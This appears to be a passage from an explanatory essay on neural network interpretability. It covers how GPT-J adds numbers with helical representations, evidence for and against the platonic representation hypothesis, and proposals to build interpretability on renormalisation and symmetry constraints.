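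Further interventions showed which parts of GPT-J carry out each step of the addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token of the prompt. The hidden neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 account for about 84% of the heads' combined effect. When all but 1% of the neurons were fixed at their average values, GPT-J still solved 80% of the sums.

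Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suggest that the neurons use the same trigonometric identities as the clock. Finding a helix for the sum doesn't rule out the pizza algorithm, which also produces waves that depend on a + b. One could distinguish the two algorithms by keeping a single circle and checking whether the strength of the answer depends on a − b, as Zhong and colleagues did for the small networks.

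In GPT-J, interventions have established several parts of the mechanism, but the central step is still a hypothesis. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama, which has a different kind of hidden layer. The method also doesn't cover arithmetic in general, since the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on three of five other tasks: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0.

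### Do different networks learn the same representation?

The three language models represent numbers in a similar way, although each was trained separately. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this happens much more widely. According to their *Platonic representation hypothesis*, networks represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable, even if one processes images and another processes captions.

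Individual neurons needn't match for this to be true. One can instead compare the similarities between inputs within each network. Let h_A(x) and h_B(x) be the activations of two networks for input x. The networks are perfectly *aligned* if, for every pair of inputs,

h_B(x₁)·h_B(x₂) = c · h_A(x₁)·h_A(x₂),

with the same constant c throughout. Up to a change of scale, the activations then differ only by a rotation or reflection.

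In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that deep linear networks can become perfectly aligned, even if they differ in width and depth and are trained on differently transformed versions of the same data. Each network also has fixed matrices before and after its trainable layers, which stand in for the rest of a larger network. This is surprising because a linear network has infinitely many best solutions, and almost none of them are aligned with those of another network.

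The network with two weights shows how training can favour some solutions over others that are equally good. Suppose the target is 6 plus random noise ε. Once ab = 6, the gradients for one example are −εb and −εa, so the sum of their squares is ε²(a² + b²). Among all weights with ab = 6, this sum is smallest when a = b ≈ 2.45 or a = b ≈ −2.45. To a good approximation, SGD behaves as though the loss included a small extra term proportional to the average squared gradient. Since the loss is the same for all these solutions, even a small extra term can determine which one SGD reaches.

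Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so a run that starts at a = 2 and b = 1 ends near 2.77 and 2.16. SGD shrinks a² − b² towards zero, halving it about every 6,500 steps when the step size is 0.01 and the noise has typical size 1. The order of limits matters here too. If the step size goes to zero first, SGD becomes gradient flow and the final weights still depend on the starting weights. If training continues long enough at each step size, the weights become balanced however small the steps are.

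A hidden layer with one neuron is too simple to test alignment. Suppose instead that two networks, each with two layers, are trained to output the same two independent quantities. The first network receives both quantities unchanged. The second receives the second quantity multiplied by nine, as if someone had changed its units, but must still output the original value. SGD with equal noise in both outputs gives both networks a hidden layer that responds equally to the two quantities. Under gradient flow with a very small amount of weight decay, the first network's hidden layer still responds equally to both, but the second network's responds three times as strongly to the second quantity as to the first. The two hidden layers then score about 0.78 on *CKA*, a standard measure of alignment with a maximum of 1.

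Weight decay, which engineers often use, therefore breaks the result. So do differences in what the two datasets contain, transformations of the target outputs, and training that ends at a saddle point. Large steps can prevent a network from reaching an aligned solution if the loss is too steep there. The proof also requires the network's remaining errors to be independent of the input, which may not be true if some inputs are harder than others.

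### How well the proof fits real networks

The prediction does extend to some nonlinear networks. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) trained pairs of six-layer networks on differently transformed versions of MNIST. Every layer of one network became almost perfectly aligned with every layer of the other, whether the networks were linear or used tanh. They also compared two image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These were clearly but imperfectly aligned, and their later layers matched better than their earliest ones. The proof predicts no such difference between layers.

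Alignment is weak in larger comparisons across different kinds of network. Ziyin and Chuang put the usual CKA score at around 0.2. A score this low may be little evidence of similarity, because two unrelated sets of random activations, with 250 dimensions of equal variance and 1,000 inputs, would also score about 0.2.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the inputs of one network and measuring how much alignment remained by chance. Wider networks score higher by chance on measures like CKA. Deeper ones do too, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. After the correction, the tendency of larger networks to be more alike largely disappeared on measures that use all the similarities between inputs at once. The nearest neighbours of each input still matched across networks,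 but the distances between those neighbours did not.

This could mean that networks agree only about small neighbourhoods. But *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour test uses only which inputs are close, while measures like CKA cover the whole dataset and also use how similar the inputs are. The researchers therefore tested whether networks agree on which inputs are connected across the whole dataset. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, then counted the links that two networks shared. This agreement also rose with the networks' capacity. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

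The pattern that carries over to large networks is therefore weaker than the one in the proof. Perfect alignment would make all distances match after a single change of scale, but large networks match much more closely in which inputs are related than in how far apart those inputs are. There is also little evidence that they match for the reason given in the proof. Huh and colleagues had suggested other causes, including greater capacity, a bias towards simple solutions and training on many tasks. The proof doesn't require any of these, but they may still matter in practice.

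The proof does suggest useful experiments. It predicts that transforming the targets will reduce alignment while transforming the inputs will not, and Ziyin and Chuang say that no one has confirmed the prediction about targets. One could also train large networks with and without weight decay to test the prediction that weight decay reduces alignment. Small experiments by Ziyin and colleagues support that prediction, but if it failed in large networks, their similarity would need a different explanation.

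### Interpretability at different scales

These cases connect structural and causal explanation one phenomenon at a time. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes developing a general method by adapting renormalisation, so that researchers could describe a network at a chosen level of detail and bound the error from leaving out the rest.

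Researchers who use interpretability tools already have to choose a level of detail. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool developed after work on toy models of superposition, rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers choose the length of the list. A short list might contain one feature for scientists, while a longer one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to looking at a physical system in finer detail. They distinguish the level of detail that a tool imposes from the level at which the network learned to make distinctions, and they want the tool's level to fit the network's.

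In a magnet, distance is a natural scale for grouping spins. A network has several candidate scales. For a diffusion model, the scale could be the amount of noise in an image, since increasing noise hides textures before it hides the overall composition. For a language model, it could be the length of the passage, because the topic changes more slowly than the grammar. Greenspan and colleagues think the right scale may combine several such quantities. They stress that they aren't claiming networks can be renormalised in the strict sense used in physics.

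So far this is mainly a research programme. Vaintrob and co-authors see signs that networks process information at several scales, but say much less work exists on interpretability tools that use renormalisation explicitly. The guarantees are a goal, and power laws could make them hard to obtain. Suppose a weight matrix has 4,000 modes whose strengths fall as i^(−0.4), within the range Vaintrob gives for real networks. Keeping the strongest 1,000 leaves out about 29% of the total squared strength. With no clear gap between important and unimportant modes, researchers would need to show that the omitted part doesn't affect the behaviour they care about.

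### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics" that would derive general facts about training and representations, as physics does for matter, while interpretability would study the parts of particular networks, as biology does for organisms. In modular addition, learning mechanics would include the argument from symmetry, and interpretability would include the search for the heads and neurons that combine the waves. They hope that theory will eventually give interpretability firmer foundations.

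The physics side has some practical results. Yang and Hu's work on width led to ways of choosing a learning rate on a small network and reusing it on a large one, and scaling laws help engineers decide how to divide a computing budget between network size and data. These results concern training as a whole, so an interpreter can't use them to identify which part of a network produces a particular answer.

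Simon and colleagues also emphasise accurate predictions for the average case over guarantees for the worst case. This suits someone predicting a model's loss, but a safety researcher may care about a rare input on which the model behaves dangerously. Greenspan and colleagues aim their programme at problems like the safety researcher's. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small, handcrafted settings, so a failure in a toy network wouldn't necessarily count against using the theory for large ones. But they need to say in advance which networks the theory covers, or failed predictions will be too easy to excuse.

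### Defining interpretability by symmetry

Barbiero and colleagues (2026) give structure a larger role by defining interpretability itself in terms of symmetry constraints. One possible constraint would require two methods to always reach the same conclusion. The first method translates a network's activations into human concepts and then reasons with those concepts. The second lets the network finish its computation and then translates the result. The equation for causal abstraction has the same form, so researchers already know how to test some constraints of this kind.

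An exact definition is easier to check than a general demand that networks be understandable. But critics can object that it doesn't specify how a violation leads to a concrete failure. This gap is serious because real networks will probably satisfy such constraints only approximately, and the size of a violation can be a poor predictor of its consequences. In the network with two weights, large steps changed the conserved quantity far more than they changed the final weights. Adding a tiny term to the loss w⁴, however, doubled the learning coefficient.

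Suppose the two routes to a conclusion disagree on 1% of inputs. The violation may not matter if those inputs contain harmless spelling mistakes, but if they include most of the dangerous requests a model receives, an interpreter relying on the concepts would miss the most important cases. To make the definition useful for safety, researchers would have to connect each constraint to the errors that follow when it fails, either by bounding those errors or by testing the network.

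### What an interpreter can use

A structural result can tell an interpreter what to look for and what to expect in another training run. It can't show what a particular network does with what they find:

| | What the structural result suggests | What requires an intervention on the network in question |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Changing one feature will slightly disturb many others | Which features a particular change disturbs, and whether the answer changes |
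| Addition | Numbers will have periodic representations, probably with periods suited to decimal notation | Whether the network uses them for a given task, and how it combines them |
| Aligned representations | Inputs that are close together in one network will often be close in another, though neurons won't correspond | Whether a direction found in one network controls the same behaviour in another |

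Expectations like these can be quantitative. In a model of width 4,096, two typical features in superposition have an overlap of about 1/64. If 100 other features are active with strength 1 and their contributions have random signs, they change the reading of a given feature by about 0.16. An effect of this size isn't enough to show that the connection between the features serves a function. A much larger effect would be worth investigating.

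Structural results can also help researchers choose an intervention. Joshi and colleagues compare a network to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't reveal which is magnetised, but a magnet will. Similarly, the clock and pizza algorithms both give correct answers, but their mathematics suggests an intervention that distinguishes them.

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in one language model's activations that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If a second model has a similar representation, the researcher can use ordinary prompts to estimate how the two models' activations correspond and predict the matching direction in the second. They still have to test this prediction by changing the second model's activations along that direction, because the model might represent harmful requests in a similar way without using that direction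 to refuse them, or other pathways might compensate for the change.

Addition also shows how to adapt a structural argument to a different model. Gemma 2 9B receives each digit of a number as a separate token, so we might expect it to represent each digit on a circle with a period of 10. To add 37 and 58, the model would then have to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. A researcher could look for a part that represents the carry, replace its activation with the one from 31 + 58, which has no carry, and see whether the answer changes from 95 to 85.
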